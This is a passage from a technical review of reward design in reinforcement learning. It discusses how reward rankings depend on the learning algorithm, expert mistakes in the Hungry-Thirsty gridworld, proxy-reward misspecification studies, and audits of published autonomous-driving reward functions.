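To see how common such reversals are, Booth and colleagues ranked all the rewards in one context, ranked them again in another, and compared the two lists using Kendall's tau. This statistic looks at every pair of rewards and checks whether both lists put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

τ is 1 for identical lists, −1 for reversed lists and about 0 for unrelated lists. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. The version they used also adjusts for ties.

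| Contexts compared | Rewards | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 54% |
| Discount 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 56% |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 63% |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 57% |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 50% |
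| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

A reward that beats another at a discount factor of 0.99 has about a 54% chance of also beating it at 0.8, barely better than a coin toss. Reward rankings agree most strongly between PPO and A2C, which are closely related algorithms. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the true metric itself.

The most striking case is the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1]. It scored 232,055 with DDQN, or about 46 steps without hunger per run. With A2C it scored 107, or about one such step in every 47 runs.

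### How much of the disagreement is overfitting?

Noise can also produce low values of tau. Booth and colleagues picked the DDQN and A2C case because the gap was so large, and extreme results tend to shrink on repetition. When they trained each algorithm 30 more times on that reward, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still statistically significant, but it had roughly halved.

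Something similar happened to the reward that had ranked first at a discount factor of 0.8. In 1,000 new trainings at 0.8, it averaged 43.8 steps without hunger per run, while reward A from the table above, which had ranked first at 0.99, averaged 53.6. Reward A also did well at 0.5. It is the true metric multiplied by 0.55 and lowered by 0.05, which doesn't change the task because every run has the same length. So at least one reward worked well at all three discount factors, even though the overall rankings hardly agreed.

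Tau is also a poor guide to whether the same rewards work in two contexts. Suppose that 5 rewards out of 100 succeed in both contexts, the other 95 fail in both, and luck determines how the failures rank. Tau would be only about 0.1, even though exactly the same rewards work in both contexts. Ranking the rewards twice in the same context, with fresh random numbers, would show how much noise alone lowers tau. Booth and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

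Changing the discount factor can also change which policy is best. Knox distinguishes the problem's discount factor, which helps define what counts as good, from the algorithm's, which may be set lower to make learning more stable. In the gridworld experiments, Q-learning used one discount factor for both purposes. Two of the rewards that Booth and colleagues retested show why this matters.

Learners given the reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5] averaged about 50 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.99 and 5 at 0.5. This reward makes being only hungry slightly worse than being hungry and thirsty, so drinking is worthwhile only if later meals make up for the loss. At 0.5, later meals have too little weight to do so. Even with food and water three steps apart, drinking and walking to the food is worth about −0.14, while staying thirsty forever is worth −0.10, so the best policy for a thirsty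 animal is never to drink again. Even a perfect learner would fail with this reward at 0.5, so the failure is due to an invalid task specification.

The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] showed the opposite pattern, with about 6 steps at a discount factor of 0.99 and 47 at 0.8. The best policy is correct at both values, because only eating can improve on −1. The difference must therefore come from the learner. A likely reason is that its estimates start near zero. A life of constant hunger is worth −5 at 0.8 but −100 at 0.99, so at 0.99 the estimates must fall twenty times as far before they are useful.

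The rankings mix both kinds of case. Booth and colleagues removed only the most obviously wrong rewards from the set of 5,196, and it is unclear how many of the rest have the right best policy at each discount factor. The comparison of learning rates avoids this problem because a reward's best policy doesn't depend on the learning rate. Tau was still only 0.11 in that comparison, and since changes in the best policy can't explain this, the remaining explanations are noise and real dependence on the learner.

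The comparison of algorithms also kept the discount factor fixed. Its 107 rewards had all passed a validity test, but only with food and water in easy positions. This test can miss problems, as the reward with the huge gap between DDQN and A2C shows. That reward gives 0.2 for being hungry but not thirsty, so an animal that stays at the water and keeps drinking earns at least 0.17 per step. Going back and forth for food earns about 0.40 per step when food and water are 5 steps apart, but only about 0.13 when they are in opposite corners of the larger grid, 16 steps apart, so in that worst case the best policy is to stay at the water. But opposite corners make up only a third of the possible layouts, so this can't explain A2C's almost complete failure. More likely, A2C found the water and never learned that leaving it was worthwhile.

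The experiments show that overfitting happens, including between rewards that both describe the task correctly, but not how common it is. With 107 rewards, chance alone would produce a tau of at least 0.1, positive or negative, about one time in eight, so several of the comparisons between algorithms are also compatible with weak agreement.

### Defining the reward twice

Booth and colleagues also recommend defining two reward functions, one as part of the task and one as a learning-algorithm setting that the engineer is free to change. Knox suggests plotting both returns during training, so that the engineer can see if the training return keeps rising while the task return falls.

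The separation also makes comparisons between algorithms fairer. If a laboratory tunes a reward while using PPO and then publishes it as a benchmark, a rival algorithm that does worse on it may be a worse algorithm, or it may just need a different training reward. The problem is greater if the benchmark also uses the tuned reward to score the policies. Booth and colleagues point out that the same applies to ablation studies, in which researchers remove one part of an algorithm to see whether it helps. If they tuned the reward with that part in place, performance may drop because the reward no longer fits, even if the part contributes nothing.

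A fair comparison would give each algorithm the same budget for tuning its own training reward and judge the results by one fixed task metric. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026), which uses a language model to write training rewards, follows part of this plan. It gives every candidate reward the same amount of training and uses a success criterion that is separate from the reward.

An algorithm's settings, like its reward, can make a comparison unfair. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) collects cases in which an algorithm's apparent superiority came mostly from its settings. In one, researchers reported that their new method beat an older one called Rainbow at Atari games, but others later found that a properly tuned Rainbow was much stronger. Booth and colleagues used one implementation and one standard set of settings for each neural-network algorithm,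 so some of the failures they saw might disappear with better settings and the same reward.

For example, SAC, an algorithm that can reuse old experience, had long done worse than PPO at training legged robots in large parallel simulations. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) eliminated the difference by changing how SAC starts its policy, how it estimates returns over several steps and how it handles runs cut off by a time limit. An engineer who blamed the reward for SAC's poor results might have spent months tuning it when the problem was in the algorithm.

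### Tuning the reward and the learner together

In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) studied the same dependence in tasks closer to real robotics. They began with Lunar Lander, where the true task metric was how quickly a simulated spacecraft landed. They paired each of three learner settings with each of three reward weights. For each pair, they tested every combination of 100 values of the setting and 100 values of the weight, training PPO ten times per combination, or 100,000 times per pair.

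The best weight on distance from the landing pad changed a lot with the learner's settings, and in some cases a small change in the weight separated success from failure. The best weight on velocity changed less, and the best weight on tilting hardly changed, staying mostly near zero. Some ranges of weights did badly whatever the settings.

They then let a search program tune the reward weights, the learner's settings or both on four simulated tasks. The search scored each policy by the task metric, not by the reward used in training, as Booth and colleagues recommend. The table gives typical scores for three of the tasks. For Ant (a four-legged robot) and Humanoid (a two-legged one), the score is the distance travelled. For Wipe, it is the amount of dirt a robot arm removes from a table, up to a maximum of 142.

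| Task and algorithm | Default values | Reward weights tuned | Learner settings tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

In Wipe, tuning the seven reward weights alone achieved very little, while tuning the learner's settings brought the arm close to the maximum. An engineer who kept adjusting the reward to fix poor wiping would have been working on the wrong part of the system. With SAC on Humanoid, tuning the reward weights helped more than tuning the learner's settings. Dierkes and colleagues found no pattern that an engineer could use to decide in advance which to tune, and they recommend searching over both together. The joint search took little more computing time than the separate ones, although it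 had more values to choose from.

They also searched carefully over the learner's settings while drawing the reward weights at random. This scored 134 in Wipe and 5,913 with SAC on Humanoid, almost as good as the full joint search. These scores suggest that good weights for these tasks aren't extremely rare once the learner is set up well. They don't show that any weights would work, because a search keeps only its best result.

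The average score can hide unreliable behaviour, so Dierkes and colleagues repeated the search with a penalty for variation between runs. With SAC on Humanoid, the penalty cut the typical variation from 12% of the average score to 1%, and the average stayed about the same. An engineer who judges a reward by watching a few good runs can miss this variation.

These experiments show that the best reward depends on the learner, but Dierkes and colleagues did not test how well SAC learns with the weights they had found for PPO, or the reverse. They changed only the weights of the reward's existing terms, not its form.

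Some more recent systems still hold the learner fixed. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) searches for a reward for a fixed power-grid problem without changing the learning algorithm or its settings, so the reward it finds may suit only that learner. *Reward Training Wheels* (2025) instead adjusts the weights of helper rewards while the robot is learning, since the weights that help a beginner may not help later.

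In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an AI agent improved the training of a four-legged robot. The agent took reward terms from public code and tuned them, but progress also depended on the terrain, the rules for restarting runs and the stability of the simulator. The paper makes no general claim about which of its two learning methods is better, which is sensible because it is hard to tell which of several simultaneous changes made the difference.

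Retraining for every weight takes a lot of computing, but it may be possible to predict the effect of some weights instead. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) trained a simulated two-joint arm with two different weights on the penalty for forceful movement, 1 and 5, and used the results to predict how the arm would behave at 2, 3 and 4. A tool like this could help an engineer see how sensitive the behaviour is to a weight, but it would describe only one learner and might miss a sudden change between the two trained values.

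### A stronger learner can do worse

Switching to a better learner can also expose a fault in the reward that a weaker learner had hidden. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this with nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards in four simulations: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. Some proxies gave the right goals the wrong weights, some measured the wrong quantity, and some measured the right quantity in too small an area. Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of very different sizes on each proxy and scored the resulting policies by the true reward.

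For five of the nine proxies, greater capability led to a lower true reward. In four of these cases, the behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

In one of the four, cars joined a motorway from a slip road. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks learned to let their car merge, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks learned to keep the car stopped on the slip road.

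Some invented figures show why stopping can earn a higher proxy reward than merging. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one more is waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 slow to 27 metres per second. If it stops, the average speed is 20 · 30 / 21, or about 28.6 metres per second, so stopping scores higher on the proxy. But over a distance of 2.7 kilometres, merging gives everyone a journey of 100 seconds. If the car instead waits ten minutes before joining an empty road, the average journey takes about 119 seconds, even though the other 20 drivers save 10 seconds each.

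An engineer who tuned this reward with a small network would have seen cars merging properly. Moving to a larger network, normally an improvement, would then have made the traffic worse.

Network size is only a rough measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues tried other measures. Longer training on the Atari game first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic simulation left the proxy reward about the same but reduced the true reward. More accurate information about infections in the pandemic simulation slightly reduced the true reward.

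Checking that the proxy and the true reward usually rise and fall together would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 trajectories at a time, and it was usually strongly positive even where training on the proxy did harm. The motorway example was the only clear exception.

More capability doesn't always hurt. Four of the nine proxies caused no loss, and in one version of the Atari game, larger networks did better on both measures. The researchers also designed the proxies to be flawed, so the five failures can't be used to estimate how often an engineer's tuned reward would fail in this way. None of the simulations involved a robot arm or a walking machine. The study does show that good behaviour from a small network isn't evidence that the reward will be safe with a large one.

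Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. They took a policy that people had checked and found acceptable, and measured how differently a new policy acted in the same situations. One detector ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 89% of the time in a traffic task, but only 45% of the time in the pandemic task, where guessing would give 50%. Every detector they report did worse than guessing, or only a little better, on at least one task.

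### Staying close to a trusted policy

A trusted policy can also limit training itself. *Correlated Proxies* starts from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it agrees with the true objective under the behaviour they have in mind. For example, high average speed goes with short journeys when people drive normally, but this stops being true when a learner discovers something that drivers almost never do, such as stopping on the slip road indefinitely.

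The paper therefore measures the correlation r between proxy and true reward under a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. It counts a policy trained on the proxy as reward hacking only if its true return is lower than the base policy's. This avoids the strictness of the hackability theorem, under which almost any imperfect proxy fails. It also leads to a guarantee:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

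Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy. The quantity χ² measures how much the new policy's mixture of states and actions differs from the base policy's.

Suppose r is 0.8. A new policy with a proxy gain of 0.4 and a χ² of 0.25 has a guaranteed true gain of (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8, or about 0.13. Another policy has a larger proxy gain, 0.5, but a χ² of 1. The formula gives (0.5 − 0.6)/0.8, which is negative, so this policy might be worse than the base policy. It has moved too far into situations where nobody knows whether the proxy can be trusted.

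The method turns this into a training rule by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base policy. *Correlated Proxies* tested it in three of the simulations that Pan and colleagues used. The table shows true reward, where values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
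| Trained on proxy, with penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without the penalty, training on the proxy was disastrous in all three settings. With it, the policy improved on the base policy every time. It achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward in traffic and insulin dosing, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. The penalty keeps the policy close to familiar behaviour, so it can't reach a much better policy that behaves very differently.

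How the method measures the distance between policies also matters. A common alternative compares the two policies' actions one state at a time, and it failed to improve on the base policy in the insulin simulation. By that measure, giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change, but over many steps it can move the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Comparing the states the policies reach detects this.

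The main difficulty for an engineer tuning a robot's reward is finding a base policy, which may not exist when a robot is learning to walk for the first time. The method fits better when the engineer already has a well-tested policy and wants to retrain with a stronger algorithm or a larger network. Even then, the engineer still has to choose the penalty strength. The results in the table use the strength that gave the best true reward, but an engineer who could measure true reward reliably would have less need for a proxy.

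## Observation of experts tuning a reward

To see how people design rewards in practice, Booth and colleagues asked 30 experts to train an agent for Hungry-Thirsty, the grid where an animal has to drink before it can eat, and took notes as they worked. The 107 expert-written rewards in the comparison of algorithms came from these experts.

### An hour with a notebook

The participants came from four American research universities. One was a postdoctoral researcher, 17 were PhD students, 5 were research master's students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. To count as an expert, a person had to have done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a class that covered it in depth, so some may have known the subject mainly from coursework.

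Each participant had an hour with an interactive notebook, a web page that runs code, and thought aloud throughout. They chose the four numbers of the reward, a learning algorithm and its settings however they liked. The notebook presented the reward first to some participants and the algorithm first to others, so that the order wouldn't bias everyone towards adjusting the reward. During training it plotted the true task metric, the return under the participant's own reward, and a map of where the animal spent its time. Participants could also watch a trained animal and look back at their earlier attempts.

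After 55 minutes, participants submitted their best combination of reward, algorithm and settings. Everyone received $40, and those whose submission produced one of the ten best agents received another $10. Participants had to train at least three agents, but the experimenter told them they could train the same one three times, so the rule didn't force anyone to change the reward. The first 12 participants worked on a 6-by-6 grid. They struggled, and the researchers gave the other 18 a 4-by-4 grid.

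This was easier than most robotics work in one respect, because the true metric existed and the notebook plotted it, but the limited time made it harder. On the researchers' computer, a full training of 5,000 runs took about three minutes with DDQN and eight and a half with A2C, so an hour allowed only a handful of attempts.

### What the participants did

Twenty-eight of the 30 experts tried more than one reward, and the average was 4.1. All but one added shaping, presumably out of habit or because they expected to need it. But every available algorithm could learn from the true metric itself, the sparse reward [0, 0, 1, 1], where the four numbers are again for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither.

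Booth and colleagues gave every statement in the transcripts a short label, then grouped the 990 labels into 212 narrow themes and those into 10 broad ones. The participants' methods varied. Sixteen named a specific error at least once before changing a reward. P5, for instance, realised that the penalty for being hungry and thirsty was too large, because the animal would incur it on every walk back to the water. Others went by hearsay or guesswork. P25 had heard that the scale of the rewards was important. P28 gave reasons for three of the four numbers and then set the last to "some arbitrary small value". Many people switched between methods within the hour, so "trial and error" here covers both careful diagnosis and guessing.

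### Testing whether the rewards described the task

On a small grid, researchers can check whether a reward correctly specifies the task by using value iteration instead of training an agent. Value iteration calculates the best policy from the rules of the world, so poor learning can't hide a fault in the reward or be mistaken for one.

Booth and colleagues calculated the best policy under the sparse reward with a discount factor of 0.99, and the best policy under the participant's reward with the participant's own discount factor. They tried both policies on 100 runs with the same random numbers. If both averaged the same number of steps without hunger, they counted the reward as valid for that placement of food and water. Participants had to write a reward that worked in all 12 placements, with the food in any of four corners and the water in any of the other three.

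| Grid | Participants | Valid in the easiest placement | Valid in the hardest placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 12 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 by 4 | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| Both | 30 | 25 (83%) | 14 (47%) |

In the easiest placement, food and water are in adjacent corners, 5 steps apart on the larger grid and 3 on the smaller. In the hardest, they are in opposite corners, 16 steps apart on the larger grid and 9 on the smaller. Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that was invalid in the hardest placement.

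Two thirds of the experts got this wrong on the larger grid and 8 of 18 did on the smaller one, so "most experts" is accurate only for the larger grid. With 30 people, the rate among similar experts could plausibly be from about 36% to 70%. The test is also strict, since a policy slightly short of the best counts as a failure, and a participant could fail because of a low discount factor as well as because of the reward.

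The participants' own checks were likely to miss the fault. The notebook drew a new placement for each training run and used it throughout. A third of the placements are in opposite corners, so a participant who trained the final reward only once had a two-in-three chance of never seeing it tested on one of them.

### Ranking states by how good they are

Twenty-five participants (83%) chose their reward values by ranking the four states. P25 gave 1 to the best state, neither hungry nor thirsty, and −1 to the worst, both hungry and thirsty, and judged not being thirsty better than not being hungry. The best policy under the resulting reward, [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0], is to stay at the water and drink forever.

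With the food nine steps away and no discounting, an animal that stays at the water and drinks at every step earns 0.3 per step if constant drinking keeps thirst away entirely. If thirst can still return for a single step between drinks, the animal earns about 0.18 per step.

An animal that sets off for the food has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, so its chance of arriving without thirst is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39.

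| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eating until thirst returns (on average) | 10 | 8.65 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 2.65 |

That is 0.09 per step, at most half of what the animal would have earned by staying where it was. On the other 61% of trips, it gets thirsty on the way and has to turn back, losing about 4 points in about 10 steps. Averaged over all trips, travelling earns −0.08 per step.

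P25's numbers make sense for single moments, since being only hungry is better than being hungry and thirsty. But the learner maximises the sum of rewards over a run, and the animal can stay only hungry for nearly all of that run without penalty, while each meal requires a long walk in the worst state. Booth and colleagues call choosing rewards by judging single moments myopic, and consider it the main cause of the invalid rewards.

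P25 also got the ranking wrong, because only hunger affects the true metric. Swapping the two middle numbers corrects the ranking but doesn't make the reward safe. The next table gives the average reward per step, calculated in the same way, for three shaped rewards and the sparse one.

| Reward | Staying at the water | Fetching food 3 steps away | Fetching food 9 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| P25: [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1] | 0.18 to 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.08 |
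| P25 with the middle numbers swapped | −0.41 to −0.35 | 0.19 | −0.32 |
| P23: [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1] | 0.45 to 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
| Sparse: [0, 0, 1, 1] | 0 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

With the numbers swapped, fetching food earns slightly more than staying at the water when the food is nine steps away. At 16 steps, the worst case on the larger grid, fetching food earns −0.53 and staying at the water is again the better choice, even though the ranking now agrees with the task. Under the sparse reward, staying earns nothing, so fetching food earns more at any distance. P25's original reward is just about right when the food is three steps away, so an engineer who tested it there would have seen the animal eat.

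Only nine participants (30%) mentioned how reward adds up over time or how often the animal would visit each state. One of them, P23, described this trap. P23 said that a positive reward for being only hungry is a bad idea, and that a negative one for being hungry and thirsty makes it worse, because the animal will then collect reward at the water and not look for food. Yet the reward in P23's row has both features and fails in opposite corners. The paper doesn't say whether P23 made the remark before or after choosing those numbers. Either way, someone who knows about the trap still needs arithmetic like the above to work out whether a particular set of numbers falls into it at the longest distance.

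The evidence that myopia is the main cause comes from the transcripts and is inconclusive. Twenty-five people ranked the states but only 16 wrote invalid rewards, so at least nine of those who ranked still wrote a valid one. The paper doesn't report whether the nine people who thought about accumulation did better than the rest, which would help test the explanation. Myopia does fit earlier work by Knox and Peter Stone, which Booth and colleagues cite, where non-experts who trained an agent by giving it feedback were similarly short-sighted.

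In the lecture on specifying aligned problems, Knox asks whether the word "reward" is itself harmful. In ordinary speech, a reward is for something good that has just happened, which encourages people to judge one state at a time. Motion planners use the same quantity with its sign reversed and call it a cost, and people are more used to adding up costs.

### Did they overfit?

Many participants kept editing after they had a reward that described the task. To see whether this left them with a worse one, Booth and colleagues trained DDQN, PPO and A2C on every reward each participant had tried, as in the computer experiments. They counted a participant as having overfit if a reward the participant had dropped beat the final one by at least 20,000 points with at least one of the three algorithms. That threshold equals an average of 4 more steps without hunger in each of the 5,000 training runs.

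They applied this test to the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final reward was valid in the easiest placement. Fifteen (68%) had overfit.

In the most extreme case, participant P20 tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which scored 138,092 with DDQN, or about 28 steps without hunger per run. P20 then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which scored 1,031, or about one such step in every five runs.

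The submitted reward is [−0.05, 0.15, 0.05, 1] multiplied by 100, which leaves the best policy unchanged. On the smaller grid, both of P20's rewards make fetching food the best policy even at nine steps. A wrong task description is therefore unlikely to explain the collapse. More probably, DDQN's network had settings that suited small numbers and failed to handle returns a hundred times larger. Another participant, P27, had argued that the scaling factor should be very large because the animal might find little food. That argument sounds reasonable, but following it could have led to the same result.

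P20 may still have chosen sensibly. The test does not account for the algorithm and settings P20 was using. P20's reward also had one of the largest score differences between PPO and A2C, so at least one of those algorithms could learn from it. The bonus depended on how well the submitted combination of reward, algorithm and settings performed, and the task did not require a reward that would also work with other algorithms.

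The 68% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A participant who tried four rewards discarded three, and comparing those under three algorithms gives nine chances for a discarded reward to beat the final one. If one comparison in ten passed the threshold by chance, and the comparisons were independent, 61% of participants would count as having overfit. The one-in-ten rate is hypothetical, but the scores were noisy. For instance, the extreme DDQN score from the computer experiments fell by about 93,000 points when repeated, more than four times the threshold.

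The test also doesn't show that tuning made things worse. Someone who picked the final reward at random from four candidates would miss the best one for any given algorithm three times in four. To show overfitting in the full sense, the researchers would also have to show that the final reward was better in the participant's own setup, and they didn't test that.

Booth and colleagues also used a stricter measure, comparing rewards by their average score over all three algorithms. By that measure, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfit. (This count leaves out six people for invalid rewards, while the main results imply five.) P28, who had picked one number arbitrarily, submitted a reward that averaged 8,793 after discarding one that averaged 35,367. The stricter measure is less affected by luck, and it is probably the better estimate of how often people discarded a reward that would have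 worked for more learning algorithms.

### Was trial and error to blame?

Everyone in the study worked in their own way, and no comparison group used a different method. The invalid rewards may therefore be due to the difficulty of reward design rather than to trial and error. People who had to write one reward without revising it might have done worse.

The published numbers allow a rough check on whether tuning filtered out invalid rewards. Thirty participants tried an average of 4.1 rewards each, or about 123 in total, and 107 different ones passed the validity test in easy placements. That is at least 87% of the rewards they tried, compared with 83% of those they submitted. There is no sign that the final choices were valid more often than the earlier attempts, although the comparison is crude and doesn't cover the hardest placement.

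A proper answer requires comparing methods. An earlier study, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), did this in gridworlds, where people designed a reward either for each environment separately or for all environments at once. Two later studies, *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, each had 11 practitioners choose or tune rewards with and without a score for how well a reward matches human preferences.

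Booth (2024) sums up the result in the doctoral thesis *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* by saying that experts often write erroneous specifications "even in a trivial setting". If people make mistakes choosing four numbers with a metric plotted in front of them, they should find it harder to choose a dozen weights for a walking robot. But in Hungry-Thirsty the animal can repeat a tempting subgoal for ever, which is why setting rewards by ranking states works badly there. The same habit would do less harm in a robot task that ends on success or whose subgoals the robot can achieve only once. Most of these participants were also students with an hour to work, whereas engineers have weeks and can consult colleagues.

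None of the later studies repeats the original experiment. The closest in subject is *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025), which tested people without AI expertise. Fifteen participants watched videos of three simulated tasks: a robot carrying a suitcase, an arm stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to pick up a passenger and keep its battery charged. For each video, they wrote a reward by scoring combinations of facts and actions, and separately wrote a goal by listing the facts that should be true at the end. The researchers then used value iteration to check whether the reward produced the behaviour in the video.

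In 53% of cases, the reward didn't lead to the right behaviour. Another 9% of the rewards allowed the right behaviour but also others that scored equally well. Goals did worse, with 82% wrong, mostly because participants listed conditions that had been true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding the suitcase. In two follow-up versions, the error rate for rewards was 33%, and goals did about as well. Participants still found rewards harder to write, taking about 149 seconds for each, compared with 82 for a goal.

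A separate group of 15 looked at a finished reward and picked which of three videos showed the behavior it would produce, and 91% of their answers were right. Reading a reward seems easier than writing one, at least with three options to choose from and a simple task.

This 53% matches the 53% of experts with invalid rewards only by coincidence. The participants had no robot to train, so they did no tuning. Rani and colleagues also point out that the robots in their tasks couldn't get stuck in loops, which rules out an error like P25's.

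## Audits of published reward functions for self-driving cars

The experts in the gridworld study had an hour to write a reward, while researchers who publish a driving reward can take months, and reviewers read their work before it appears. Knox and colleagues examined whether these published rewards describe good driving. They wrote down a few simple drives, such as one that ends in a crash, and calculated the return each drive would get under each reward, without training any policies.

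"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 publications. They include every paper on reinforcement learning for driving that the review team found at a top robotics or machine-learning venue, plus several from respected specialist driving venues. Nine of the ten papers studied in detail left out part of the problem description, such as the discount factor or the rule for ending a run.

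### The eight checks

| Check | What the auditor looks for | Result in the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for a way of driving rather than for an outcome, with no argument that this is harmless | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Wrong preferences | Two drives that people would rank one way and the reward ranks the other way | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Wrong risk tolerance | Driving earns more than parking even at a crash rate people would find unacceptable | 9 of 9 rewards |
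| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that the reward encourages | No blatant case, one mild one |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters but doesn't affect the reward | 10 of 10 rewards |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome, such as a collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward to improve a learner's results | All 8 teams that described their process |
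| Incomplete description | A paper that omits the full reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the rule for ending a run | 9 of 10 papers |

In the 2023 journal version, failing any of the first five checks means the reward function has a flaw, while failing any of the last three is only a warning. The earlier preprint had four checks of each kind and treated missing attributes as a warning.

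The finding that reward functions leave out important attributes is weaker than it looks. Knox and colleagues compared each function with their own list of eight things that matter in driving, including fuel, wear on the vehicle and effects on people outside it. They call this comparison highly subjective. Some omissions may also be reasonable, since a study that simulates one junction may have good reason to ignore tyre wear.

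### Rewarding a style of driving

The shaped rewards encouraged the car to overtake or keep its distance from other vehicles, and penalised it for changing lanes, leaving the centre of the lane or not steering straight. One also penalised it for having the turn signal on. These rules of thumb about good driving have obvious exceptions. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

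A fuel term can also conflict with safety, since accelerating out of danger burns fuel. But people care about saving fuel, so if the term is weighted correctly, trading some fuel economy for safety, or the reverse, makes the drive better overall. Nobody cares about straight steering for its own sake, so a policy that gives up safety to steer straighter only makes the drive worse.

Eight of the ten papers studied in detail used shaping. None of them separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee such as the one potential-based shaping provides. Only three reported the return their policies earned. Without the return, a reader who learns that a car often crashed can't tell whether the algorithm learned badly or the reward made crashing worthwhile.

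Deciding what counts as shaping takes judgement when a paper never states its true objective. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 papers used shaping, thought two more were arguable and found no shaping in the other four.

### A crash that scores better than parking

For the second check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They assumed that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allowed the comparison (in the tenth task, a collision seems to be impossible), and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

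The table shows five of the nine, with returns from the paper's appendix.

| Task | Penalty for a collision | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA, a driving simulator | 0.00002 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 10 | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Motorway with overtaking | 10 | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Turn at a junction | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Short drive through a crowd | about 2,330 | about −2,340 | −120 | −31.4 |

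(The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash in the last row, which leaves out the car's speed. The value above follows from the reward's formula and agrees with the paper's final result.)

In the first row, the penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The next three rewards all subtract 10 points for a collision, but the crash scores lower than parking only under the junction reward. That reward gives just 1 point for arriving, so a penalty of 10 is large by comparison. The roundabout reward gives almost 5 points for every tenth of a second at the ideal speed, so the collision penalty cancels the points from about a fifth of a second at that speed. Parking would score higher than the crash there only if the penalty exceeded 661.

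Knox and colleagues calculated these returns without discounting, although nearly all the papers used a discount factor in training. With the roundabout paper's own discount factor, the crash still returns more than parking, about 520 compared with about −29.

Arriving safely gets the most reward in every row, so a car that could always arrive safely would have no reason to crash. The order of the other two outcomes matters when a safe arrival is unlikely or impossible. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) repeats an example from Knox and colleagues in which an obstacle blocks the road. Hitting the obstacle ends the penalties for waiting, just as a fall ended the walking robot's energy penalties. Under the junction reward, with no discounting and no time limit, waiting longer than 200 seconds brings a larger total penalty than crashing.

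### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward can rank the three drives correctly and still allow far too many crashes. In a lecture, Knox uses a reward that gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives on 90% of its trips and crashes on the other 10% has an average return of 0.9 · 10 − 0.1 · 50 = 4, which is higher than the 0 for staying parked, even though few people would ride in that car.

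The third check finds the success rate p at which driving and parking earn the same. This is the indifference point:

G(park) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

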